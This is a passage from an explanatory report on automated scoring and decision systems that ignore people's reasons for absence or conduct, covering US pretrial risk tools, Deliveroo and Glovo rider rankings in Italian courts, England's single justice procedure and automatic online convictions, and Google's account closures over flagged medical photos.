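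These limits rest on what the tool is for. The court noted that a sentence serves several purposes and that the chance of future crime has no bearing on how much blame someone deserves for a past crime. It called a risk tool "a poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence.

In practice, the permitted and forbidden uses of a risk score are hard to separate. A judge who decides that an offender cannot be supervised safely in the community will usually send him to prison, so a score used to assess supervision also affects who goes to prison. In her concurrence in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it, and worried that the majority had used the two words interchangeably. Loomis's sentencing judge said that he would have passed the same sentence without the scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this, and an appeal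 court can seldom disprove such a statement.

### How judges in Virginia used the scores

Virginia introduced risk assessment for felony sentencing across the state in 2002. The scores came with explicit recommendations, which judges were free to ignore. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied tens of thousands of felony convictions from 2000 to 2004, according to The Washington Informer. They could therefore compare sentences and reoffending before and after judges began to receive the scores.

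*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reports that judges responded to risk scores by giving longer sentences than before to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell as a result, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The published version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) also reports no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in the incarceration rate.

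Leniency toward young defendants explains part of this. Their scores were high because young people reoffend more often, but judges systematically gave them lighter sentences than the scores implied. Stevenson and Doleac connect this with the long-standing practice of treating youth as a mitigating factor. Such leniency is a mistake if a judge wants only to prevent crime, but it is part of her job if she also wants to punish people no more than they deserve. The researchers point out that earlier studies may have overstated how badly judges predict, because they counted this leniency as error.

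The leniency was only partial. The Washington Informer reports from the 2019 version that defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated after the change, and that their sentences became 12 per cent longer relative to those of older defendants. These increases are compatible with leniency. For example, if judges had locked up 40 of every 100 young defendants before the change, and following the recommendations would have raised that to 50, locking up 44 would be more lenient than the recommendations but harsher than before.

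Some judges may not have realised that an offender's youth raised the risk score. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) cites a survey in which only 29 per cent of Virginia judges said they were very familiar with their risk tool, and 22 per cent were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it. The article also discusses work by Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin, who object that a judge can show mercy because an offender is young and then unknowingly cancel it by following a score that is higher for the same reason. For example, a judge might cut six months from a sentence because the offender is 19, then add six months because he is high risk, when he is high risk largely because he is 19. If the report showed how much of the score came from age, the judge could at least decide whether to cancel the reduction.

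The Virginia results show that judges would not use one of the tool's best predictors as the recommendations required, which limited what the tool could achieve. They do not show that it predicted badly. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) draw a similar lesson from Virginia and Kentucky, where the effects of risk assessment depended heavily on how judges used it.

### The case for the tools

Supporters of risk scores reply that a forecast is not an accusation. An insurer who charges a 19-year-old more for car insurance doesn't blame him for being 19. The PSA's guide describes its scores as information for judges to weigh along with everything else. Multnomah County uses them to decide how closely to monitor people whom the judge has agreed to release with conditions, not to decide who stays in jail. People at the lowest level of monitoring report to nobody, while those at the highest level phone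 in every week and may have to attend one meeting a month in person.

This defence is good when the consequence is a phone call but much weaker when it is prison, because imprisonment expresses blame whatever the judge intended. Even a phone call can matter to someone with an unreliable phone, since each new reporting duty is another one they might miss.

Supporters have a stronger argument when they ask what judges would do without the scores. American courts have long usually relied on money bail, which discriminates by wealth more directly than any points table. With bail set at $1,000, Neil can pay and leave the state again, while Carla stays in jail because she has no savings. In the Lake County interviews, 92 per cent of participants could not post bail within two or three days. The R Street Institute's *Addressing Court No-Shows Effectively* concludes that cash bail does little to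 improve attendance. Detention may also do lasting harm. Currin cites a review of 57 studies in which detained defendants had about twice the odds of conviction of those released, though stronger evidence against those detained could explain some of the difference.

Lovins and Magnuson note that judges without scores also set different conditions for similar defendants, because each has their own way of weighing homelessness and drug use alongside a person's record. The PSA ignores homelessness and drug use. It also leaves out jail terms served in place of paying a fine and missed hearings about unpaid fines. Its designers evidently decided that some effects of poverty should not count. Absences caused by a missed bus could also be left out if courts recorded the reason for an absence when they withdrew the warrant.

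Lovins and Magnuson tested the scores' accuracy on 7,077 people in Multnomah County whose cases had closed between June 2023 and December 2025. About 15 per cent of people with the lowest failure-to-appear score missed a hearing, compared with 43 per cent of those with the highest. In a random pair of one person who missed court and one who did not, the person who missed court would have the higher score about 63 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. For people charged with felonies the figure was 59 per cent, which the evaluators call weak. They suggest this is because felony cases last longer and give people more chances to miss a hearing.

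The tool's warning of future violence was barely better than chance, at 52 per cent. The county had already decided not to show the warning to judges, and the evaluators supported that decision. A judge who saw it might have kept someone in jail because of a nearly worthless prediction.

These figures are good enough to help a county decide whom to phone, but they are poor grounds for judging a person's character, since most people with the highest score still attended every hearing. The PSA also has not clearly made release decisions fairer. Some people hoped that it would correct judges' biases, and others feared that it would make them worse. In a trial by Harvard's Access to Justice Lab in Dane County, giving court officials the PSA neither improved nor worsened racial or gender disparities, according to Currin.

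### Changes in law and court practice

Illinois has written something close to Gouldin's distinction into law. The state ended cash bail in 2023 and, as the news site Davis Vanguard describes, allows detention for a risk of "willful" flight. Under the statute, isolated absences from court are not in themselves evidence of that risk. A prosecutor who wanted to detain Carla as a flight risk would therefore need more than her missed hearing, but Neil's move to another state would be strong evidence against him.

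Texas has made missed hearings easier for judges to find. Since 1 April 2026, the report that Texas judges receive before setting bail has shown failures to appear under a separate tab instead of within the criminal history, according to the Texas Judicial Branch's *Final PSRS Implementation of Senate Bill 9* (2026). A judge who can see at once that someone has missed four hearings in a year may well make a better decision. But the change also makes a single absence more prominent, and the judge will have to ask why the person was absent unless the court that recorded the absence also noted the reason.

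In Dane County, defendants had attended every required hearing so far in only 64 per cent of cases open in October 2025. Currin recommends that the county enrol everyone in text reminders unless they opt out, check contact details at each hearing and write the messages in plain language. Based on her findings from Lake County, she also suggests flexible scheduling, grace periods and remote hearings for people who live outside the county. A grace period would have helped Carla more than any change to the points, because she would have had no failure to appear on her record if the judge had waited until the next morning to issue a warrant.

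## Deliveroo's ranking of riders in Italy

The food delivery company Deliveroo ignored almost every reason its riders in Italy had for missing a shift, much as American courts often do not record why a defendant missed a hearing. Until November 2020 it scored riders on their attendance, and those with low scores had to choose from the shifts that others had left. On 31 December 2020 the Tribunale di Bologna, the city's court of first instance, ruled that this system was indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm* (Purificato, 2021) describes the ruling as unprecedented in Europe.

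The case concerned the booking system that the riders' contract called "self-service booking". Commentators often call this system "Frank", but Deliveroo told the court that Frank was a different algorithm, which assigned orders to riders and had nothing to do with their scores.

### How the scores affected later work

Riders could book sessions in a particular delivery zone. Every Monday Deliveroo opened the next week's calendar in three stages. The 15 per cent of riders with the best scores could book from 11 am, the next 25 per cent from 3 pm and everyone else from 5 pm.

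A rider's group depended on two scores that Deliveroo calculated from her last 14 days of work. Her reliability score fell if she booked a session and did not log in within the first 15 minutes. Her participation score reflected how often she was available between 8 and 10 pm from Friday to Sunday, the busiest hours for takeaway food. She could cancel a session without penalty if she gave at least 24 hours' notice.

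Antonio Prisco, a rider who had been in all three groups, testified that he could book as many as 40 hours a week in the first, between 13 and 17 in the second, and one or two in the third. These figures are his estimate, but Deliveroo's witness, Martino Madelli, agreed that the first group had more choice.

Suppose Elena, a rider in the second group, has booked 50 hours over her last 14 working days and logged in on time for 45 of them. Deliveroo never gave the court its formula, but if reliability is the share of booked hours she attended, hers is 90 per cent. At 5 pm on Saturday her son develops a high fever, so she stays at home and misses the four hours she has booked from 6 to 10 pm. If Saturday replaces a day in the 14-day count on which she worked four hours, she has now attended 41 hours out of 50, and her reliability falls to 82 per cent. She has also missed two peak hours.

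On Monday she is in the third group. By Prisco's estimate, she can book about two hours for the following week instead of 15. At €10 an hour, she loses €40 on the night her son is ill and another €130 the week after. The effect could last for months, because the scores covered days worked, not calendar days. If she works only one day a week, the missed Saturday will count against her for about 14 weeks.

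Elena could have cancelled at five o'clock, but the witnesses disagreed about whether that would have helped. Deliveroo maintained that late cancellations had no effect on the scores. Yet it told riders on its website that cancelling late, while not affecting reliability, could lower their statistics because the day would then count among the 14. Madelli first denied any effect, then accepted that participation might suffer. Prisco said that cancelling weekend sessions late had cut his reliability from 86 to 81 per cent and moved him from the second group to the third. The judge, Chiara Zompì, found that a late cancellation could lower at least the participation score. Elena would probably have lost less by cancelling than by not appearing, but she could not be sure that cancelling would leave her scores unchanged.

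### Why the court found discrimination

Three local unions brought the case, mainly on behalf of riders who went on strike, though they also raised illness, disability and childcare. Deliveroo acknowledged that it neither knew nor wanted to know why riders missed sessions. The judge held that this indifference made the system potentially discriminatory. A rider who stayed away on a whim lost the same points as one who was on strike, ill or looking after a sick child, so Deliveroo was treating different situations alike.

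Under Italian law, which follows an EU directive, a neutral rule can be discriminatory if it may put people at a particular disadvantage because of their religion, personal beliefs, disability, age or sexual orientation. The unions therefore did not have to prove that Deliveroo meant to harm anyone. Following Italy's highest court, the judge counted union activity as an expression of personal belief. A company can defend such a rule by showing that it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Deliveroo argued that its riders were self-employed and that cancellations freed sessions for others. The judge objected that riders who cancelled late or failed to appear had no chance to justify it, even with proof of a reason that the law protects. She did not object to rewarding early cancellation.

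Madelli's testimony then weakened Deliveroo's case. He said the company did consider the reason for an absence when there was evidence that an accident had kept a rider from working over consecutive shifts, or when the site had crashed. In those cases, staff used a program that simulated the rider's attendance or removed the missing period from her statistics. The company's internal procedures allowed no other exceptions. The judge concluded that Deliveroo could take off the "blindfold" whenever it wanted, and had chosen to leave it on for strikes, illness and family care.

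Deliveroo already had a way to correct a score and staff who used it. Accepting a doctor's note would have required a new policy and some extra work, but no new technology, so Deliveroo could not excuse ignoring riders' reasons by saying that software cannot consider them.

De Petris (2024), in *Il potenziale discriminatorio multifattoriale dell'algoritmo di Glovo*, cites Marzia Barbera's view that the judge could have found direct discrimination, because the system's designers could reasonably have foreseen its effects. Direct discrimination is much harder to justify than indirect discrimination. The judge's more cautious label of indirect discrimination seems to fit the rule better, though, because it also penalised riders who overslept.

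Elena's legal position is weaker than a striker's. The decree's list of protected characteristics does not mention parents, and although the judge extended her reasoning to riders with sick children, in her formal conclusion she named only strikers. One of the judge's main arguments was that cancelling a shift in advance defeats the purpose of a strike, because the company can replace the striker. This doesn't apply to Elena, who would be glad if someone took her shift. The legal position of a rider who misses work because she cannot afford to repair her bicycle is weaker still, since poverty is not on the list either.

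### What evidence of harm the court required

The law allowed the unions to sue on behalf of a group whose members could not be identified individually, so they did not have to name a rider who had suffered discrimination. They had to present facts that made discrimination likely, and Deliveroo then had to disprove it. The company's refusal to explain its calculations therefore counted against it.

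The unions relied on Deliveroo's published rules and on testimony. A union official, Silvia Simoncini, said that riders were reluctant to strike because they expected to lose future work as well as that day's pay. Nobody counted how many riders had dropped a group because of a strike or an illness. Prisco described a fall in his own score, but in the testimony quoted by the court he did not say why he had cancelled. The evidence was enough to show how the rule worked, but not how much income riders lost.

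The judge ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 and to publish the ruling on its website, with an extract in a national newspaper. She awarded nothing to individual riders.

### Deliveroo's replies

On 2 November 2020, less than four weeks before the final hearing, Deliveroo stopped using the scores to control access to bookings, and it asked the judge to close the case for that reason. She refused because the unions had also asked for a declaration and damages, and Deliveroo still denied doing anything wrong. The change still helped later riders, and it was a better remedy than a list of accepted excuses, because under it Elena would not have had to tell anyone about her son. It did nothing for riders who had already lost work, and without a ruling Deliveroo could have brought the system back.

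The company also argued that riders were free to choose their hours, since they could refuse any order and log in without a booking. A freelance plumber who fails to turn up may also lose a customer, whatever his reason, and Deliveroo could fairly say that independence involves such risks. But the plumber can explain himself to the customer, and Italian discrimination law expressly covers access to self-employed work.

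Logging in without a booking was a poor alternative. A rider could do so only if her zone still had a session available, and Prisco said he had never found one. Madelli thought it unlikely that bookings would fill every session but accepted that some mornings might be fully booked. Deliveroo also suggested that a sick or striking rider could log in and then refuse every order. But the app checked her location and let her log in only from inside the delivery zone, so Elena would have had to leave her feverish son and go there just to refuse orders.

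Finally, Deliveroo objected that the unions had not shown that any riders were members. The judge replied that the unions needed neither members among the riders nor concrete cases of discrimination. In a later case, Foodinho, the Italian company behind the delivery app Glovo, put the objection more forcefully, arguing that courts should not rule on hypothetical discrimination. That is a good argument against compensating a rider for losses she has not proved, but a much weaker one against changing a scoring rule, because anyone who reads the rule can work out what will happen to a rider who goes on strike.

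### The Glovo ruling in Palermo

The Tribunale di Palermo rejected Foodinho's argument on 17 November 2023. It held that unions could challenge a practice with a real potential to discriminate, even if they identified no victim.

Foodinho gave its couriers an "excellence score" based on customer reviews, the number of deliveries in the past 28 days, work at dinner time on weekends and holidays, and missed bookings. Couriers with higher scores could book slots earlier. The company replied that few slots filled up, but the judge answered that the disadvantage counted even if it was rare, and that choosing one's hours first is valuable in itself.

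The judge ruled that the points for frequent deliveries and peak hours discriminated against couriers who were less available because of age, disability, or personal or family circumstances. The peak-hours points also disadvantaged observant Jews, who could not work on Saturdays. The penalty for failing to appear, although only 5 per cent of the score, discriminated against strikers because it ignored why they were absent. Foodinho had suggested that strikers could check in and refuse orders, or declare why they were absent. The judge held that a company may not dictate how workers strike.

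This ruling helps Elena more than the one in Bologna because it expressly covers family circumstances. It also goes further, since a courier with a disability could lose priority simply by making fewer deliveries, without missing a shift. The judge stressed that Foodinho had not put forward any business need for its criteria, so a company that did might get a different result.

He ordered Foodinho to pay the unions €40,000 and, after consulting them, to draw up a plan to remove the effects of the discrimination. He refused to add a fine for each day of delay because compliance would mean substantially reorganising the business.

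### The Platform Work Directive

Only a lawsuit revealed that Deliveroo's staff could correct a score. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, gives workers other ways to learn such facts. According to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance and must consult workers' representatives before changing those systems. The Directive also presumes that people are employees if a platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

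Article 10, on human oversight, requires platforms to evaluate at least every two years how automated decisions affect workers, including whether they receive equal treatment. The staff responsible must have the authority to override the system. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or make any other equally harmful decision. Article 11 entitles workers to an explanation of automated decisions and to a contact person with whom they can discuss the facts and reasons behind them. If a worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

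Under these rules Elena could ask why she had dropped to the third group and explain that her son had been ill. She could also argue that a person should have made the decision, because a fall from 15 hours a week to two is as harmful as a restriction on her account. But neither article lists the reasons that excuse an absence. A reviewer who followed Deliveroo's old procedures would have confirmed her score, and she might have lost two weeks' work by the time the reply was due. To change the result, she would still need an argument like the ones that succeeded in Bologna and Palermo.

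Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to a survey by the news site EUobserver (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the Directive, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Germany had not published a draft law by late September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). Unions warned that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws, according to EUobserver's own report (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*).

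Where the Directive is not yet in national law, workers depend largely on older rules, but breaking those rules can still be costly for a platform. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for using automated systems to dismiss drivers.

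## Convictions without a hearing in England and Wales

Deliveroo gave its riders no way to explain why they had missed a shift. Courts in England and Wales send defendants in minor cases a form with a box for explaining what happened, but most defendants don't return it. One magistrate then decides the case on the papers. In 2022 Parliament approved a faster route, the automatic online conviction, in which software convicts a person who pleads guilty and imposes a fixed penalty, with no box for an explanation. This route is law, but in January 2024 ministers withdrew the draft regulations that would have specified the first offences it covers.

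### The notice, the plea and the magistrate

The single justice procedure, which dates from 2015, deals with adults accused of offences that cannot lead to prison, such as speeding, travelling without a ticket or having no television licence. According to *Industrial-scale prosecution?* (Gibbs, 2025), a report for the charity Transform Justice, 780,383 prosecutions were brought under the procedure in 2024, more than half of all criminal prosecutions. The prosecutors include police forces, local councils, rail companies and the vehicle licensing agency, the DVLA.

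The prosecutor sends the defendant a notice with the charge and the evidence, which is often just a short statement from an enforcement officer. The notice goes by first-class post or email, as a minister confirmed in an answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament (2025). The defendant has three weeks to reply on paper or online, and nobody sends a reminder. She can plead not guilty and have a trial, or plead guilty and ask for a hearing. If she pleads guilty without asking for one, she can describe her circumstances in the mitigation box and give details of her income.

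A magistrate, supported by a legal adviser, then reads the prosecutor's statement and whatever the defendant has sent. Neither side is present, nor is the public. A magistrate may get through a hundred cases in a day, which would leave less than four minutes for each in a six-hour day.

Nearly everyone convicted has to pay a fine, a surcharge for victims' services and the prosecutor's costs. In one example from Gibbs, a passenger without a valid ticket on London's transport network owed about £565, including £250 for the prosecutor's costs and £6.70 for the fare.

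### Why most defendants say nothing

The defendant enters no plea in 73 per cent of cases, or about 570,000 a year. Unlike Michigan's software, which treated a claimant's silence as proof of fraud, an English magistrate has to consider the prosecutor's evidence, but nearly always convicts.

No one has properly studied why so few people reply. Some surely ignore the notice, but others may never have received it, and the prosecutor has to prove only that it was sent. The Metropolitan Police told Gibbs that it had no proof that its notices arrived. One rail passenger won an appeal against a penalty fare and discovered four years later that a court had convicted him of fare evasion.

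The government points out that many defendants failed to respond before 2015 too. Gibbs replies that the share has since risen considerably, most likely because of the new procedure. She may be right, but the range of offences has also grown, and people accused of dropping litter reply much less often than average.

Failing to respond to a prosecution is especially costly for people with little money. A magistrate who knows that a defendant is poor will try to lower the fine, but one who has no information about the defendant's income imposes the average amount. The courts service found that people on lower incomes were more likely to face prosecution and less likely to respond, so many of those who need a lower fine do not get one.

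A defendant who did not know about the case can make a formal declaration that cancels the conviction and starts the process again. The government has no figures on how many do. Gibbs estimates that hundreds do, while 570,000 notices went unanswered.

### Mitigation that arrives after the decision to prosecute

Most of these offences are "strict liability", which means the prosecutor does not have to prove that the defendant intended to break the law. In 2024, for example, courts used the procedure to convict 21,608 parents whose children had not attended school regularly. A parent has a defence if the child was ill, but not if a teenager refused to go.

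Because there are so few defences, a defendant's illness or poverty will seldom lead to an acquittal. It could make more difference earlier, when the prosecutor decides whether prosecuting is in the public interest. Lawyers at the Crown Prosecution Service, which handles most serious crime, must consider a suspect's ill health at that stage, but they do not bring these cases.

The organisations that bring these prosecutions often know nothing about the person they are prosecuting. The Ministry of Justice's *Consultation on the oversight and regulation of private prosecutors* (2025) acknowledges that prosecutors have no opportunity to review mitigation before the magistrate decides, and that in some cases the mitigation showed that the prosecution had not been in the public interest. The Metropolitan Police told Gibbs that it does not ask about defendants' circumstances. The DVLA said that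 it considers any mitigation it receives, and that if a driver writes only to the court, the magistrate can take the mitigation into account when sentencing. Mitigation that would have been a good reason not to prosecute may therefore only reduce the fine.

Magistrates can correct this by referring a case back to the prosecutor. They can also give an absolute discharge, which spares the defendant a fine but leaves her with a conviction. Only about 1 per cent of people sentenced receive any kind of discharge. Even if every discharge went to someone who had replied, fewer than 4 in every 100 people who replied would have received one. Perhaps few of the others had a strong reason, but the public cannot see the files. Tristan Kirk, a reporter at the *Evening Standard*, has asked for individual files and found many vulnerable defendants, according to Gibbs. Because he picks cases that look unusual,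 his findings cannot show how common such defendants are.

Christian Waters, the defendant whose case Gibbs documents most fully, travelled without a ticket in 2022 because of a broken ticket machine, not illness or poverty. He went to the ticket window at his destination to pay, but a Northern Rail officer stopped him before he reached the front of the queue. Waters lost an appeal against the penalty fare, and the company then prosecuted him for deliberate fare evasion. He pleaded not guilty and asked for help on an internet forum for rail users, where someone noticed that the law did not allow companies to use the single justice procedure for that offence. The company dropped the case just before the court hearing.

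Waters kept complaining, and the courts eventually quashed about 59,000 convictions obtained by several rail companies. For five years, neither the magistrates nor their legal advisers had noticed that these prosecutions were unlawful, although the error was in the charge, which every magistrate had to read. People who missed that could easily miss a sentence in the mitigation box that hints at a mental illness.

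### Sections 16G to 16M

The Magistrates' Courts Act 1980 sets the rules for automatic online conviction. Under section 16G, the process begins with an electronic message to the defendant, which must explain that if she intends to plead guilty, she may agree to be convicted and penalised under the next sections. She accepts by sending an electronic reply that pleads guilty and agrees to the conviction and penalty. A reply that *purports* to come from her counts as hers.

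Under section 16H, this acceptance is enough to convict her, and no magistrate is involved in the conviction or the penalty. This applies only if regulations have already named the offence, she was at least 18 when charged, and the prosecutor served the documents correctly. Section 16I makes her liable for a fine fixed in advance, a surcharge, prosecution costs and, in some cases, compensation.

Section 16J allows the fine to vary with the circumstances of the offence. Ministers could therefore set a lower fine for, say, a passenger whose purse had just been stolen, although someone would have to decide how the software should check her story. Section 16K treats the costs and surcharge as though a magistrates' court had ordered them. Under section 16L the defendant receives an electronic notice of what she owes. Section 16M lets a court set aside a conviction it considers unjust, so a human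 can still intervene, but only after the conviction and only if someone raises the problem.

### Which offences it covers

The government first proposed the idea in 2016. Its first bill fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2017 election, as The Register's *Ministry of Justice scraps 'conviction by computer' law* (2017) reported. Parliament passed the current sections in 2022, and they took effect on 7 November 2023. They cannot be used until regulations name an offence.

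The government published draft regulations that December. The draft, *The Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980 (Automatic Online Conviction and Standard Statutory Penalty)* (2024), covered three kinds of offence and set the same fine for everyone who committed a given offence.

| Offence in the draft | Fine | Surcharge | Maximum compensation | Maximum total before prosecution costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
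| No valid train ticket | £66 | £26.40 | £10 | £102.40 |
| No valid tram or metro ticket | £80 | £32 | £10 | £122 |
| Fishing with a rod but no licence | £123 | £49.20 | £10 | £182.20 |

The government withdrew the draft on 23 January 2024. UK Parliament's official record, *Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980 (Automatic Online Conviction and Standard Statutory Penalty)* (2023), states that the draft "cannot become law" and gives no reason. In July 2025 Gibbs wrote that the scheme was still not in use and that there was no official explanation. The sections were therefore in force then but covered no offence, so nobody could receive an automatic conviction.

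### The government's case

The Ministry of Justice's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2024) to the draft stresses that the automatic route would be voluntary. A defendant could still choose the single justice procedure or a court hearing. She would see instructions on each screen, could get help by phone, and could withdraw her agreement during a short cooling-off period. Magistrates would have more time for serious cases.

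The route would suit someone who forgot to renew his fishing licence and has nothing to add. He would know the fine before pleading guilty, whereas defendants now learn it only afterwards. He would also lose very little, because the alternative is a magistrate considering his case for a few minutes.

Legal Futures' *Computer says ‘guilty’* quotes the ministry's assurance that nobody would be "sentenced by a computer or algorithm". That is true in that ministers would set the fine and the software would only apply it. But ministers would set it without knowing anything about the defendant, and nobody would look at her case afterwards unless she complained.

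According to the memorandum, the scheme would lose £168,000 in income at first and save money later, as ministers added more offences. They could add many, since *Online convictions/statutory fixed fine*, an early Ministry of Justice impact assessment, counted about 890,000 cases a year involving minor offences with no identifiable victim. A design that does little harm to anglers could do much more harm to parents whose children miss school, if ministers extended it to them.

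### Who would know to choose a magistrate

Some people objected in the 2016 consultation that a judge should consider mitigating circumstances, according to IBTimes UK. The government responded by reserving the automatic route for defendants who offer none. This division is sensible in principle, because a magistrate can take account of an illness in a way that a fixed fine cannot. But it requires the defendant to realise that her circumstances matter, and then to turn down a quick and certain penalty so that she can describe them to a stranger.

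Suppose Ruth, whose partner threatened to beat her unless she gave false figures, leaves him. He controls the bank account, so she boards a train without a ticket. An inspector takes her name and the only address she has, and the notice arrives at the home where her partner still lives. He could accept the conviction in her name, and under section 16G his acceptance would count as hers. Gibbs points out that the existing online form has no identity check beyond a box to tick. Ruth would then have to find out about the conviction and ask a court to set it aside.

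Even if the notice reached her, she might not know what to do. If she feared serious violence that night, she might have a defence of duress, since duress does not depend on denying intent. If she did not, the abuse and her lack of money would still be mitigation. But the current notices do not explain what counts as a defence, and the form has no question about violence, disability or mental illness. Ruth could easily conclude that she is guilty because she had no ticket.

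Transport for London misled passengers for more than two years by stating on its website that intention was irrelevant to all its ticketing offences and that they might be guilty simply because they had no valid ticket. In fact, a bus passenger with a reasonable excuse has a defence, and some passengers with such an excuse may have pleaded guilty after reading the page. There is no free legal advice for these cases, and one firm charges £250 for help with mitigation, nearly four times the proposed train fine.

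The courts service found that the length of the current notice can overwhelm people who have trouble reading long documents. A few simple screens would help them. But someone who is too depressed to face a form will also be most attracted to the shortest route, which has nowhere to mention the illness.

The fixed fine of £66 could also mislead people, because it is less than half the 2024 average of £141 for travelling by rail without the correct fare and related offences. A passenger with a good salary would probably save money by paying it, but a poor passenger might do better with a magistrate, who can reduce the fine or grant a discharge. In one week's cases, fines for not having the right tube ticket went as low as £40. A defendant who does not know this may well think she is saving money by saying nothing.

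A cooling-off period helps defendants who change their minds, but not those who never learn that they had mitigation worth raising. The ministry planned to count how many defendants accepted the offer and how many withdrew, but neither figure would show how many had mitigation and did not mention it.

### Objections and reforms

Fair Trials' *Online guilty pleas* argues that the automatic route lacks safeguards for vulnerable defendants, for people with limited English and for access to legal advice. Gibbs asks how anyone could check that a prosecution was in the public interest if the defendant cannot offer mitigation and no human sees the case. In a 2021 debate, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Judicial Review and Courts Bill (Sixth sitting)*, an MP complained that the government had released no data on an online system for motoring convictions running since 2015. Such data could have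 shown how many people used the system and how they pleaded, but not whether they understood their options.

A modest change would address much of this criticism. Before offering the fixed penalty, the software could include questions about whether the defendant had been ill, in danger, unable to pay or unable to buy a ticket, and refer the case to a magistrate if any answer was "yes". Some people would say "yes" untruthfully, but they would only have their case read by a magistrate, as every defendant does now. The questions would not help anyone whose notice never arrived.

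In a March 2025 consultation on the existing procedure, the Ministry of Justice proposed that prosecutors contact defendants before starting a case, to learn about their circumstances, and read any mitigation before a magistrate does. A prosecutor could then drop a case against someone who had been seriously ill. The ministry also suggested a binding code, backed by inspections and penalties, for private prosecutors, its term for every prosecuting body outside the police and the main state agencies. Separately, it was redesigning the notice to make defendants' rights clearer.

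Prosecutors would need few staff to read every completed form, although the BBC, which is responsible for television licence prosecutions, reportedly called this impractical and inefficient. About 210,000 defendants a year enter a plea, or roughly 840 each working day. If each form took five minutes, ten full-time employees could read them all for every prosecutor in the country. Acting on what they read would take longer, but prosecutors would also save work on any case they dropped.

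A better objection is that this reform would not help the 73 per cent who send no form. Contacting people before a prosecution might reach some of them, though a second letter to a wrong address would also fail. Gibbs recommends finding out why people do not respond, making sure that notices arrive and offering more free help. Without those steps, prosecutors would read mitigation mostly from the people best able to provide it.

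The Magistrates' Association's *Magistrates back reforms to the regulation of private prosecutors* defends the speed of the procedure but calls for an independent regulator and better protection of vulnerable defendants. In December 2025 the justice minister Baroness Levitt acknowledged that errors had occurred, according to Parallel Parliament's *Prosecutions* (2025). Her colleague Sarah Sackman was asked in June 2026 when the government would respond to the consultation, which had closed in May 2025. She replied that the response would come "in due course", according to Parallel Parliament's *Private Prosecutions* (2026).

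## Content moderation and account bans

In England, a defendant who fills in the mitigation box on her plea form can expect a magistrate to read it, however quickly. When Google or Meta closes someone's account, the company decides the appeal itself, sometimes within minutes. Its software and staff check enormous numbers of uploaded images and sent messages for child abuse, threats and fraud. This material often doesn't include the fact that might clear the user, such as a doctor's request or a trafficker's threat.

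### From detection to a closed account

Companies find known abuse images by hash matching, in which software converts each confirmed abuse image into a short code, or hash, and does the same with every upload. If the codes match, the upload is a copy. Microsoft's version, PhotoDNA, was released in 2009 and recognises a picture even after small alterations, according to The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022). Google's trust and safety chief, Jasper, wrote in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* (2022) that about 90 per cent of the images Google reports match known material.

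In 2018, Google developed a classifier (a learned model that sorts images into categories) to find new abuse images. Engineers trained it on both abuse images and harmless ones so that it would not flag a child in the bath. Specialist staff check each new image it flags before Google reports it.

The classifier can lead the police to a child who is being abused now, which a match with an old image seldom does. But a new image often comes straight from the phone that took it, and that phone may belong to an abuser or to a worried parent. The classifier is therefore more likely than image matching to flag innocent families.

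Once a reviewer confirms an image, Google locks the account, searches it for more material and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American non-profit that passes serious cases to the police. Federal law requires the report, but closing the account is Google's own decision.

For less serious violations, Meta removes the post and may add a strike to the account, which expires after a year. The first strike usually brings only a warning. Further strikes bring restrictions, and Meta closes the account if enough accumulate. A user can erase a first minor strike by taking a short course on the rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that users erased more than two million strikes this way over three months.

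Under a strike system, users can keep their accounts after a single lapse, whatever caused it. But Meta closes accounts after one violation if it is serious enough, such as posting child abuse images or making a credible threat of violence. People accused of the worst conduct therefore get no second chance, so they depend most on someone hearing their explanation.

### Two fathers and their doctors

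One Friday night in February 2021, a father in San Francisco, whom The New York Times calls Mark, noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen and photographed it. This was during the pandemic, and a nurse asked the family to send pictures before a video appointment the next morning. Mark's wife sent some from his phone to hers and uploaded them to the clinic's messaging system. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, which cured the infection.

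Mark's phone had also copied the photographs to Google's servers, where the classifier flagged them. Two days after he took them, Google disabled his account for "harmful content". He filled in the appeal form and explained the infection. A few days later, Google rejected the appeal without giving a reason. He lost his emails, his contacts and the photographs of his son's first years. Google also provided his phone service, so he lost his phone number and could not receive the security codes for his other accounts.

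Within a week of the photographs, the San Francisco police had searched everything in Mark's Google account. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He tried to tell Mark, but Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation by post in December. Mark sent the police report to Google, which refused him again.

Cassio, a father in Houston, had almost the same experience a day after Mark. His son's paediatrician had asked for photographs, and he sent them to his wife through Google's chat service. He lost his account while buying a house. A detective cleared him after seeing his messages with the paediatrician, but Google did not restore the account.

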